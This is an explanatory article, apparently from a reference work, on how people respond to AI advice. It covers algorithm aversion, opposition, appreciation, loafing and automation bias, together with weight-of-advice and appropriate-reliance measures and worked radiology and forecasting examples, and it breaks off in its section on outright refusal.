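# User attitudes toward AI advice: aversion, opposition, appreciation, loafing and vigilance

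## The setting: advice from a machine and the proposed scale of attitudes

User attitudes toward AI advice are the ways people respond to a recommendation from an AI system, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a suggested answer. Some people refuse the advice, some discount it, some prefer it to advice from another person, and some accept it without checking it. Psychologists, computer scientists and human-factors engineers (who study how people operate machines) have each studied parts of this range, mostly under different names. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, put these parts on one scale that runs from outright opposition to "loafing", with "algorithmic vigilance" as the ideal point in the middle.

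Researchers use the term human-AI team for one or more people and an AI system working on the same task, where the person makes the final decision and can accept, change or reject what the system proposes. Systems that carry out their own decisions without human approval raise other questions.

Suppose a radiologist is reading a chest X-ray on which software has circled a faint shadow in the left lung and labelled it a probable tumor. If her attitude is opposition, she doesn't want software's opinion at all and turns the circle off. If it is algorithm aversion, she considers the circle but gives it less weight than she would give the same opinion from a colleague, even though the software's record is at least as good as the colleague's. If it is algorithm appreciation, she gives the circle more weight than she would give the colleague's opinion. If she is loafing, she signs the report after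 barely looking at the X-ray, because the software has already checked it. If she is vigilant, she examines the shadow herself and considers whether the software tends to get this kind of finding wrong before she accepts or rejects the label.

That description doesn't show whether there is a tumor. The radiologist who switches the circle off may have spared a healthy patient a biopsy, and the one who signs without looking may have caught a cancer early. Clinicians err both by trusting AI advice too much and by trusting it too little. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* (2026), a medical review, describes doctors who adopt an AI system's output without asking whether it fits the patient, a habit that increases in intensive care as decisions get more complex. It also describes doctors who ignore correct recommendations.

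### Formulas, experts and autopilots

The concern about people who reject good advice goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner on parole will offend again. In clinical prediction, an expert reads the file, perhaps interviews the person, and forms a judgment. In statistical or actuarial prediction, a fixed formula combines a few recorded facts, such as age, test scores and past offenses, into a number. In the studies Meehl collected, the formulas nearly always did as well as the experts or better. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even simple sums that gave every fact the same weight tended to predict better than the experts.

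If the formula is right more often than the expert, an expert who routinely sets it aside will make more mistakes than one who routinely follows it, however sound the reasons seem in each case. For a long time, researchers mainly added to the evidence that formulas do well. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (2021), a paper on forensic methods, describes how the emphasis then changed. As computing made algorithms more prominent in the 1990s, it became clear that they would help nobody unless people were willing to use them, and psychologists began to ask why so many people were not. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reluctance algorithm aversion in 2015.

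The term "algorithm aversion" has since been used in different ways. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), some researchers use it only when the algorithm is recognizably the best option, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be superior. Rejecting an adviser looks like a mistake if you know it has the better record, but may be ordinary caution if you haven't seen its record. Here the term means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm is at least as accurate as the alternative.

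Engineers who studied automation in cockpits and industrial control rooms also found that operators often trusted the machine too much. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the terms misuse and disuse, which the field still uses, and Lee and See (2004) restated them in *Trust in Automation*. Misuse covers failures that occur when people rely on automation where they should not, usually because some assumption behind it no longer holds. Disuse covers failures that occur when people reject what the automation could do for them.

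Later work traced misuse to two related causes, complacency and automation bias. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) describes both as failures of monitoring. A complacent operator watches the system less closely than the job requires, and the joint performance of operator and system suffers. Automation bias is a readiness to accept the system's output as correct, possibly because that takes the least effort. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 paper on hiring. It leads to omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the software failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which the person acts on a wrong instruction. For example, a radiologist might overlook a tumor that the software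 didn't mark on an X-ray, or send a patient with a harmless shadow for a biopsy because the software marked it.

Because operators could err in either direction, more trust was not always better, so Lee and See made "appropriate reliance" the aim of design. They argued that trust guides reliance especially when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the machine completely. The corresponding idea for attitudes is calibration. In *The more you know* (2019), Kraus and colleagues follow Bonnie Muir's 1987 work in describing trust as calibrated when it exactly matches the system's objective capabilities and actual performance, with neither misuse nor disuse. For example, a radiologist has calibrated trust if she expects her software to be right nine times in ten and it is, though she may still not know which scans it got wrong.

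### The scale of 2022

Before Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller's 2022 review, *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (2020) had already described aversion and automation bias as two obstacles to calibrated trust, with aversion leading people to trust algorithms too little and automation bias leading them to trust algorithms too much. The 2022 review added a named scale with a named ideal on it, offered as a common framework for research on human-AI teams.

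Zerilli and colleagues place opposition, defined as "extreme algorithm aversion or distrust", at one end of the scale and loafing, defined as "extreme automation complacency or bias", at the other. Algorithmic vigilance is "an ideal mid-point" between the two. Ordinary aversion therefore lies between opposition and vigilance. Appreciation lies between vigilance and loafing, because they hold that "aversive and appreciative attitudes" both damage the team's performance. On this scale, even a mild preference for the machine's advice, or a mild prejudice against it, departs from the ideal.

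The scale combines the two research traditions. Its opposition half comes from the psychology of forecasting, which typically studies experts who reject a formula's advice, and its loafing half comes from the study of operators who stop monitoring their instruments. The borrowed terms do not all describe the same kind of thing. Distrust is an opinion about the system, while complacency is a lapse in the user's own attention, so placing them at opposite ends of one scale requires an argument.

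The term "loafing" comes from social psychology, where "social loafing" means putting in less effort when working in a group than when working alone. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to machines in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*. They write that algorithmic loafing may occur when people "mindlessly adhere to machine recommendations" because they are reluctant to think the recommendations through, and they suppose that a run of correct answers from the AI can cause it. Effort separates loafing from appreciation. A radiologist can examine a film for ten minutes and still give the software more credit than she gives her colleague, and she can also approve a program's output without checking it even if she has never thought highly of the program.

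Researchers disagree about which end of the scale is more worrying. Zerilli and colleagues expect curbing aversion to matter more in the longer term than curbing appreciation. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration that puts aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of a similar spectrum, says automation bias is often the more "dangerous" of the two. In its example, a recruiter is supposed to catch a hiring algorithm's bias against minorities but approves the output instead, and so spreads the bias.

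Simple arithmetic lends some support to the 2022 view. A user who copies a system that is right in 80 of 100 cases makes 20 mistakes. If the system is right in 99, copying it leads to one mistake, and nearly every rejection of its advice is an error. Aversion therefore does more harm as systems improve. However, this arithmetic counts all mistakes alike, which does not suit the hiring example, where the mistakes repeatedly affect the same people. It also leaves out how copying the 99 correct answers affects users' ability to notice the wrong one.

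### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "trust", which researchers have used for feelings, beliefs and behavior. Most follow Lee and See, who define trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help her reach her goals when she is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and distinguishes it from reliance, which is whether people act on that party's advice. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, but they can observe reliance directly, because the user follows the advice, adjusts toward it or ignores it.

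*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from users' impression of it, their attitude of trust, and their trusting behavior. Users often form the impression from limited cues, and it can be wrong. It shapes their attitude, which may or may not lead to trusting behavior. In the radiologist's case, the four parts would be the software's real error rate, the error rate she imagines, her willingness to rely on the software, and what she writes in the report. A designer can reduce the real error rate directly but cannot program the other three, since they depend on how a person interprets what she sees.

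Some philosophers object that it makes no sense to speak of trusting a machine. They argue that genuine trust is a relation between people and depends on things like good will, which software lacks, so a person can rely on an AI system only as she relies on a chair. Everett and colleagues grant that this may be correct but reply that users still treat AI systems as something they can trust. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". For understanding how people take advice, how users think of the system matters more than whether "trust" is the right word by the philosophers' standards.

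People's attitudes toward an AI system do not always match how they use it. Everett and colleagues report much research in which people say they trust a system and then do not use it, perhaps because the risk seems high or the technology makes them anxious. They also cite newer evidence of the reverse. In a cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they changed their judgments by similar amounts after hearing from either. A person may also think little of a system but have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

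*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a questionnaire about their trust in the system and intention to believe it with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in score accounted for roughly 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often people followed the advice. They accounted for about 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations to reach a decision. People with higher scores did follow the advice more often, but the questionnaire left most of the variation unexplained. A survey finding that the public distrusts AI is therefore weak evidence that the same public ignores its advice.

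### How far people move: weight of advice

To measure reliance on a numerical question, researchers commonly use an arrangement called the judge-advisor system. A person gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

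Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, an AI system estimates 140, and the person settles on 120. The weight given to the advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the person kept the first guess and 1 if they adopted the AI system's estimate. This measure fits Lee and See's remark that reliance is often a matter of degree, rather than simply a choice between switching a machine on or off.

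This measure also gives a clean test for aversion and appreciation. The experimenter shows identical advice to two groups, tells one group that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a person, and compares the average weights. A lower weight under the algorithm label is aversion and a higher one is appreciation. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the denominator is then zero. When the two are close, small changes in the final answer change the weight a lot. For example, a first guess of 100, advice of 101 and a final answer of 103 give a weight of 3.

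A single weight does not show whether the person moved by the right amount. If the jar holds 150 sweets, the move from 100 to 120 was good but too timid, and if it holds 90, the person would have done better to stay put. Over many questions there is a best average weight, and it depends on how accurate the two parties are. Assume that the person's guesses and the AI's both scatter evenly around the truth and that their errors are unrelated. Let the person's typical error (the standard deviation) be 20 sweets and the AI's 10. A final answer that gives the advice weight w then has a squared error, on average, of

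(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²

which is smallest at w = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. At that weight the typical error falls to about 9, slightly better than the AI alone. A person who splits the difference at 0.5 ends up with a typical error of about 11, worse than if she had simply copied the machine. Splitting the difference is the best policy only when both parties are equally accurate. So a weight of 0.5 can be sensible with one adviser and wasteful with another, and the number alone does not reveal which.

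### Right advice, wrong advice, and why agreement is a poor guide

In many decisions, the user cannot move partway toward the advice. When judging whether a scan shows a tumor, for example, the user either follows the AI's advice or overrides it by giving a different answer. The advice may be right or wrong in either case, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | User follows the advice | User overrides the advice |
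|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance covers two of the cells, and a user needs both. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) note in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that AI advice is typically imperfect, so people must use discretion about following it. They define appropriate reliance as the human ability "to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination" (quoted in Raees and Papangelis). This ability differs from a general readiness to follow the machine, whether high or low.

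The rate at which users agree with the AI is easy to collect, but it does not measure their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. For example, four doctors might each read the same 100 scans with software that is right on 80 of them.

| | Scans on which the doctor agrees with the AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80 | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 |
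| Doctor B | 80 | 60 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 60 |
| Doctor C | 100 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Doctor D | 68 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |

Doctors A and B agree with the software equally often, but one of them is perfect and the other is wrong on two scans in five. Doctor C copies all the software's suggestions, while Doctor D never looks at them. D is right on 80 scans, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. She still agrees with it on 68 of the 100 scans (64 where both are right and 4 where both are wrong) without relying on it at all. C and D also get the same number of scans right, although C relies on the software completely. This illustrates a complaint in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schöffer and colleagues, 2025) that researchers often conflate how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

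Schemmer and colleagues deal with the overlap problem by asking for the user's own answer before showing the advice, then looking only at cases where the two conflict and one is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes. A user who started out wrong can switch to the correct advice or keep the wrong answer, and relative AI reliance is the share of these cases in which the user switched. A user who started out right can keep that answer or switch to the wrong advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of these cases in which the user kept the original answer.

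Suppose Doctor D now looks at the screen after writing down her own reading. She and the software disagree on 32 scans, and each is right on 16 of them. She switches to the software's answer on 12 of the scans where it is right and on 10 of those where it is wrong. Her relative AI reliance is 12/16, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 6/16, or 0.375. Switching raises her agreement with the software from 68 scans to 90, but raises her correct answers only from 80 to 82.

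The two rates show that a doctor can tell good advice from bad only if they add up to more than 1. A doctor who gives way at random, on the same fraction s of disagreements whether the advice is right or wrong, has a relative AI reliance of s and a relative self-reliance of 1 − s, which add up to exactly 1. Pushing her to trust the software more raises the first rate and lowers the second by the same amount, and with these numbers she gets 80 answers correct whatever s is. Doctor D's sum of 1.125 shows a slight ability to tell good advice from bad.

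Researchers still measure appropriate reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured it with objective data. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final answer, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a scheme based on whether the technology's influence over the user was beneficial or harmful. The choice of method changes the results. If Doctor D keeps her answer on the 4 scans where she and the software were both wrong from the start, the traditional view counts this as over-reliance, although the software did not change her mind. The approach of Schemmer and colleagues excludes those scans. Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often users agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often users switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither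 rate, nor the final score alone, shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

An overall measure of appropriate reliance can hide how people respond to wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations improve people's use of AI advice. Adding them raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, as the researchers had predicted. But when they separated right advice from wrong, they found that participants had overridden wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against taking the increase as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

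Numerical answers need a different test of reliance, because an estimate can be wrong and still be worth following. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from large language models, uses whether following the advice would have improved the person's answer. If a jar holds 150 sweets and a person who first guessed 100 switches to the model's estimate of 140, that counts as good reliance even though 140 is wrong. On a multiple-choice law-school admission test, every wrong option is equally wrong, so following incorrect advice counts as over-reliance.

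Some measures compare a person's first answer with their final one. To get the first answer, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis made people decide before they saw any advice. Twenty of the 22 also recruited laypeople rather than specialists or experienced users. In ordinary work, the machine's circle is often already on the X-ray when the radiologist opens the file. Committing to a reading first is a good part of being vigilant, and a user inclined to loaf would skip it if allowed. The usual method may therefore make people look more careful than they are on the job.

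## Algorithm aversion: discounting advice because a machine gave it

Discounting a machine's advice counts as algorithm aversion only if the machine is at least as accurate as the alternative. A radiologist who often overrides software that nobody has tested on local patients may just be cautious, if she would be as careful with an unfamiliar colleague's advice.

In the law-review article *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) think that preferring human judgment looks like a serious mistake when algorithms do better, may or may not be one when nobody knows which does better, and seems right when humans do better. An experiment meant to show that this preference is a mistake therefore has to show that the algorithm was better, and ideally that participants could have known it.

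Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates aversion based on beliefs, such as thinking the algorithm is less able than a person, from a plain dislike of choosing algorithms. Evidence that the algorithm is accurate should change those beliefs, but it may not sway someone who dislikes algorithms however good they are.

### Betting on a model after seeing it err

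The experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name used algorithms that were clearly better forecasters than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to forecast real outcomes and let them choose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their pay. The model made the same forecasts from the same information. In three of the five studies, participants played business school admissions officers. They read details of past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates on a combined measure of grades, reputation and career success. In the other two, they ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports.

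Four of the studies randomly assigned participants to four groups before the bet. One group made practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, one saw the model's forecasts beside the true results, one did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose between the model's forecasts and a human's for the paid round. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was an earlier participant. The remaining study put everyone in the group that did both.

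People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less willing to bet on it. The largest study used the airline task and had 1,036 participants. *Reproducing the original findings*, a chapter on preparing a replication, gives the counts behind these percentages:

| What participants saw before betting | Participants | Share who bet on the model |
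|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 267 | 54% |
| Only their own | 261 | 60% |
| Only the model's | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Of the 255 people who saw both the model's forecasts and their own, 230 had just watched the model make smaller errors than they did. Most of the 255 still bet on their own forecasts. On average, the model's forecast would have earned them 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for their own.

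In the first study's admissions task, 29 of the 90 people who saw both their own forecasts and the model's had done at least as well as the model over 15 practice applicants, so they had a good reason to choose themselves. When the researchers excluded such people, those who had seen the model do better were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was clear in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison and could have been due to chance in the other.

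Dietvorst and colleagues argue that this happens because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Participants' confidence ratings partly support this explanation. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human only in the study where the human was a stranger. In that study, confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.30 in the control group and 2.86 among those who saw only the model's forecasts. Confidence in the stranger was 3.11 in the control group and 2.79 among those who saw only the stranger's forecasts. The drops are fairly close, although the stranger's errors were larger. Some of the leniency in the other studies, where participants were judging their own forecasts, may therefore have been leniency toward themselves.

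People also began with expectations that were far too high. In the largest study, the control group expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to place 17 themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen only the model's forecasts expected it to get 15 right, and people who had seen only their own expected to get 8. These estimates were about half the control group's but still too high, so thinking less of the model after seeing it perform made people more accurate. They went wrong when choosing which forecasts to bet on. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's results.

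### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants predicted how high-school students had scored on a standardized math test, and were told that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or only their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose the model.

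The size of the permitted change made little difference to how many people chose the model. In a second study, 47% chose a fixed model, against 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when they could adjust it by up to 5 and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 2. People did not use the full adjustment they were allowed. For example, those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

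A third study tested whether people would keep using the model after learning how large their errors had been. Everyone used the model for ten forecasts, with or without permission to adjust them, and then saw their average error. For the next ten, more than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some form. Among people who had been allowed to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% now chose to follow them without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to. However, the people who could not adjust the forecasts had made none of their own in the first round, so they had never seen how badly they would have done.

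People often make a good model's forecasts worse when they adjust them, so limiting adjustments can protect accuracy. In the second round, people who could move the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as those who left the model alone (18.2). People who adjusted freely averaged 20.3, and people who ignored the model averaged 24.5. These groups chose their own methods, but in a randomized comparison, people offered the limited option also did better than people offered the unlimited one.

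### Repeats and contrary results

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the largest airline study as a repeat, because similar studies before the first airline experiment had given weaker results and they wanted to rule out chance. The reanalysis in *Reproducing the original findings* reproduces the published numbers from the larger study's raw data. This rules out an arithmetic error, but it cannot show that new participants would behave the same way.

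*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found the benefit of adjustable forecasts again in a new task. Its 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Among those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 51% chose to use them, compared with 74% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles. Unlimited adjustment did no visible harm this time. The average error was 100 bicycles without a limit and 110 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and all but one of them had been able to see its predictions. A limit on adjustments is therefore a sensible precaution when users have no information beyond what the model uses, but it could reduce accuracy when they do.

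Other experiments have found no aversion. In a preregistered study (one whose researchers publish their plan before collecting data), Antoniou had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they were told about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favor the human answers. This is evidence against a general dislike of anything an algorithm produces. It doesn't contradict the 2015 result, because judging a written answer is a milder test than staking money on a forecaster that has just been wrong.

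*AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, by Stachowicz and Idzikowska, is harder to reconcile with the 2015 explanation. They asked 212 people to imagine buying plane tickets, a winter coat or shares after getting advice from an AI algorithm or a human expert. Overall, participants were more willing to consult the expert again. The researchers also predicted that following bad advice would put people off the algorithm more than the expert, but the data did not support this. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, this is weak evidence against experiments in which people lost real money.

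### Why people discount the machine

Sunstein and Gaffe argue that algorithm aversion has many sources, including a desire for control, moral unease, a belief that experts have knowledge algorithms cannot have, and a greater readiness to forgive people than machines. The evidence is much better for some of these sources than for others.

The 2015 studies could not cleanly test whether people are less tolerant of machine error, because the humans in them made bigger errors than the model. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, made the errors identical. Their 594 participants read about a test of either a college admissions officer or an admissions algorithm. Each had to pick out the 30 students who had failed to graduate from 100 old applications, and each missed 16 of them. Among the half of participants who had read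 that human officers were the usual method, 55% of those who read about the officer still recommended officers for the future, while only 11% of those who read about the algorithm still recommended algorithms.

The other half had read that algorithms were the usual method, and the gap disappeared: 18% still recommended the erring officer and 19% the erring algorithm. In a second scenario, about faulty loudspeakers, the gap reversed, and 31% stood by an erring algorithm that was the usual method while 7% stood by a human newcomer. Participants still rated the algorithm's mistakes as somewhat more serious, so some intolerance of machine error remained. But much of the apparent bias against machines may be a bias against whatever is new. However, the story also described the usual method as ten years old, common to 85% of the field and essential to the system. Those are practical reasons to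 keep an imperfect method, and some participants may have been thinking about the cost of replacing it.

A common explanation for this intolerance is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a mistake shocks them. The 2015 control group's far too optimistic forecasts are consistent with this. In every group, including those that mostly bet on the human, participants thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. That does not fit the related idea that people choose humans because only a human could get a case exactly right.

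Patients and applicants may also believe that their case is unique in ways a formula will miss. In the admissions task, participants who compared themselves with the model rated themselves better at treating each student individually (3.60 on a scale where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant the human was much better). In the airline task, where the cases were states, the rating was 2.9. The belief therefore seems to be about judgments of people, but these ratings do not show that it caused anyone's bet. Work on medical AI by Chiara Longoni and colleagues in 2019, which Bohlen and colleagues cite, suggests countering the belief by presenting the algorithm as one that takes individual characteristics into account.

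Loss of control is the explanation with the strongest experimental support, since letting people make even small adjustments raised acceptance so much in both 2016 and 2025. But it may have little to do with machines. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others another person's, and stated the same error of 17.5 percentiles for both. When participants couldn't adjust the forecasts, 46% chose the algorithm's and 21% chose the other person's. When they could adjust them by up to 5 percentiles, the figures rose to 69% and 41%. People disliked handing their decision to anyone, and they disliked handing it to a stranger more than to a model. They overvalued their own judgment, but they were not averse to algorithms in the sense of giving advice less weight *because* it comes from an algorithm.

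One of the 2015 admissions studies showed the effect of this overconfidence. The researchers paid some participants for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, and others under stricter rules. The generous rule made the task feel easier and raised participants' confidence in their own forecasts from 2.67 to 3.20 on the five-point scale. Their confidence in the model barely changed, and they chose it less often. The shift in self-confidence statistically accounted for the difference in choices. Experts may be especially prone to this. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a decision rule and did worse as a result. The airline study suggests that seeing one's own errors does little to correct the problem. People who had seen only their own forecasting errors bet on the model slightly more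 often than the control group did (60% against 54%), but the difference could be due to chance.

Anticipated regret is the least well supported of the proposed causes. Regret theory holds that people choose partly to avoid blaming themselves later, so a doctor might ignore an algorithm because being wrong on its advice would feel worse than being wrong on her own judgment or a colleague's. Stachowicz and Idzikowska predicted the opposite, that people would regret a bad outcome more after advice from a human, because they would feel responsible for having trusted somebody fallible. When people had followed the advice, the study found no significant difference in regret between the two sources. However, the regret scale was unreliable because its items correlated poorly, and the regret people report afterward is not the same as the regret they foresee. Blame from others may be a better explanation.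 Stachowicz and Idzikowska cite a 2023 study by Aschauer and colleagues which suggests that managers are more willing to share responsibility with a human adviser than with an algorithm.

### Does understanding the model help?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people accept a model more readily when they can see how it works. Bohlen and colleagues cite 2019 work by Michael Yeomans and colleagues in which aversion fell when people could follow the model's reasoning. In a field experiment at Tapestry, the company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, people accepted a model less readily when they could see how it worked.

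Allocators at Tapestry decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how they used two algorithms. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, allocators received advice from a simple rule for half the decisions, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that they could not understand, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted the model's recommendations more often than the simple rule's, and they performed better with the model.

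The researchers then interviewed 14 employees, ten of them decision makers. When the simple rule recommended something surprising, allocators looked into how it had reached the recommendation, invented an explanation for why it was wrong and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because allocators believed they understood the process better than they did. Overruling the simple rule led to more empty shelves and lower revenue in situations where the two models performed about equally well, so the allocators' explanations were wrong on average.

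However, transparency was not the only difference between the models. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque one. The researchers think this reassured people who could not inspect the model themselves, and Brown quotes them attributing the result to the combination of peer involvement and opacity. Allocators might also have had a sound reason to distrust the transparent model, which ignored promotions and holidays, even if they acted on that distrust too often. The experiment shows that staff can accept an opaque model and reject a transparent one, but not how much of the difference was due to opacity alone.

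The bicycle experiment isolates transparency better, because everyone worked with the same model. Half the participants saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, raised or lowered the model's forecast. Of those who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% chose it with the graphs and 60% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average errors were slightly lower with the graphs, which may also be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect on accuracy, so a modest benefit remains possible. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the graphs described the model in general rather than the specific forecast. Even so, permission to adjust moved acceptance by 23 percentage points in the same experiment, compared with 4 for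 transparency. Explanations might affect people's ability to catch a model's errors differently from their willingness to accept the model.

### What the remedies achieve

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that moves a typical person from the middle of the untreated group to above about 59% of it. Remedies that changed the setting in which people encountered the algorithm did best, at 0.55, enough to move the typical person above about 71% of the untreated group. The researchers single out two of these as promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

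Both fit the evidence from Tapestry and from the admissions scenario, where people were more accepting of an algorithm that colleagues endorsed or that was already an established part of the system. But neither helps people tell a good algorithm from a bad one. Telling people that thousands of others found an algorithm useful would make them readier to follow it in either case. A remedy for aversion improves decisions only if the algorithm deserves more weight than people were giving it. Letting users adjust the forecasts has the advantage that they can correct errors, though participants in the 2016 studies often made the forecasts worse.

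### When aversion is reasonable

Most people who meet an algorithm outside a laboratory are in the second of the situations Sunstein and Gaffe describe, where nobody has shown them whether it beats the alternative. Suppose the radiologist reads 85 of 100 scans correctly, and the manufacturer's tests have the software at 90. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it will manage only 70 at her hospital, where the scanners are older and the patients different. Her best estimate of its accuracy is then

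0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 = 84

which is slightly worse than her own. If she has to choose between them, she is right to back herself for now, although the software will probably turn out to be better.

This justifies caution only while the doubt lasts. The hospital could test the software on 200 old scans with known diagnoses. It would get about 180 right if the manufacturer's figure holds and about 140 if her fear is correct. If it gets 180 and she still discounts it, uncertainty is no longer her reason. Uncertainty was never her whole reason if she would have trusted a new colleague on equally little evidence.

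The 2016 participants were somewhere between these two positions. They knew the model's average error, 17.5 percentiles, but not their own. They could have rejected the model without thinking badly of it, simply because they believed their own average error would be smaller. In the third study, people who relied on themselves missed by an average of 24.5 percentiles. A warning about their own record would have been more useful to them.

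Even a proven algorithm may be wrong about a particular patient. Sunstein and Gaffe say only that aversion "appears" to be a mistake when algorithms generally do better, because there may be a good reason to favor human judgment in the case at hand. If a radiologist knows that a shadow is a scar from an operation the software has no record of, she should override it. But the Tapestry allocators also thought they had good reasons. A doctor can check her reasons by recording her overrides and how they turned out.

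People also reasonably want things other than accuracy. Sunstein and Gaffe include vacation planning among their examples of the desire for control, and a person who enjoys planning a trip loses little by ignoring a better itinerary. But when a judge ignores an accurate forecast because she likes to decide for herself, defendants and the public bear the consequences. Sunstein and Gaffe also cite research that found racial discrimination by an algorithm in US tax audits. Taxpayers singled out by such a system have a sound objection to it, however accurate it is on average.

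## Opposition: refusing algorithmic advice altogether

Proof that a tax-audit system is accurate would not satisfy a taxpayer who objects that it singles out people of her race. The scale proposed by Zerilli and colleagues does not separate her kind of objection from mild aversion, except by degree. A mildly averse user might give the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.3, and an opponent might give it a weight of 0. But a weight of 0 shows only that someone ignored the advice, not why they ignored it.

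### Is refusal just strong aversion?

The argument for treating some refusals as a different attitude has three steps:

1. Good evidence that an algorithm is accurate gives an averse user a reason to stop discounting its advice.
2. Some people refuse advice for reasons that would still apply if the algorithm never made a mistake.
3. Evidence of accuracy gives these people no reason to change their minds, so their refusal is not an extreme form of aversion.

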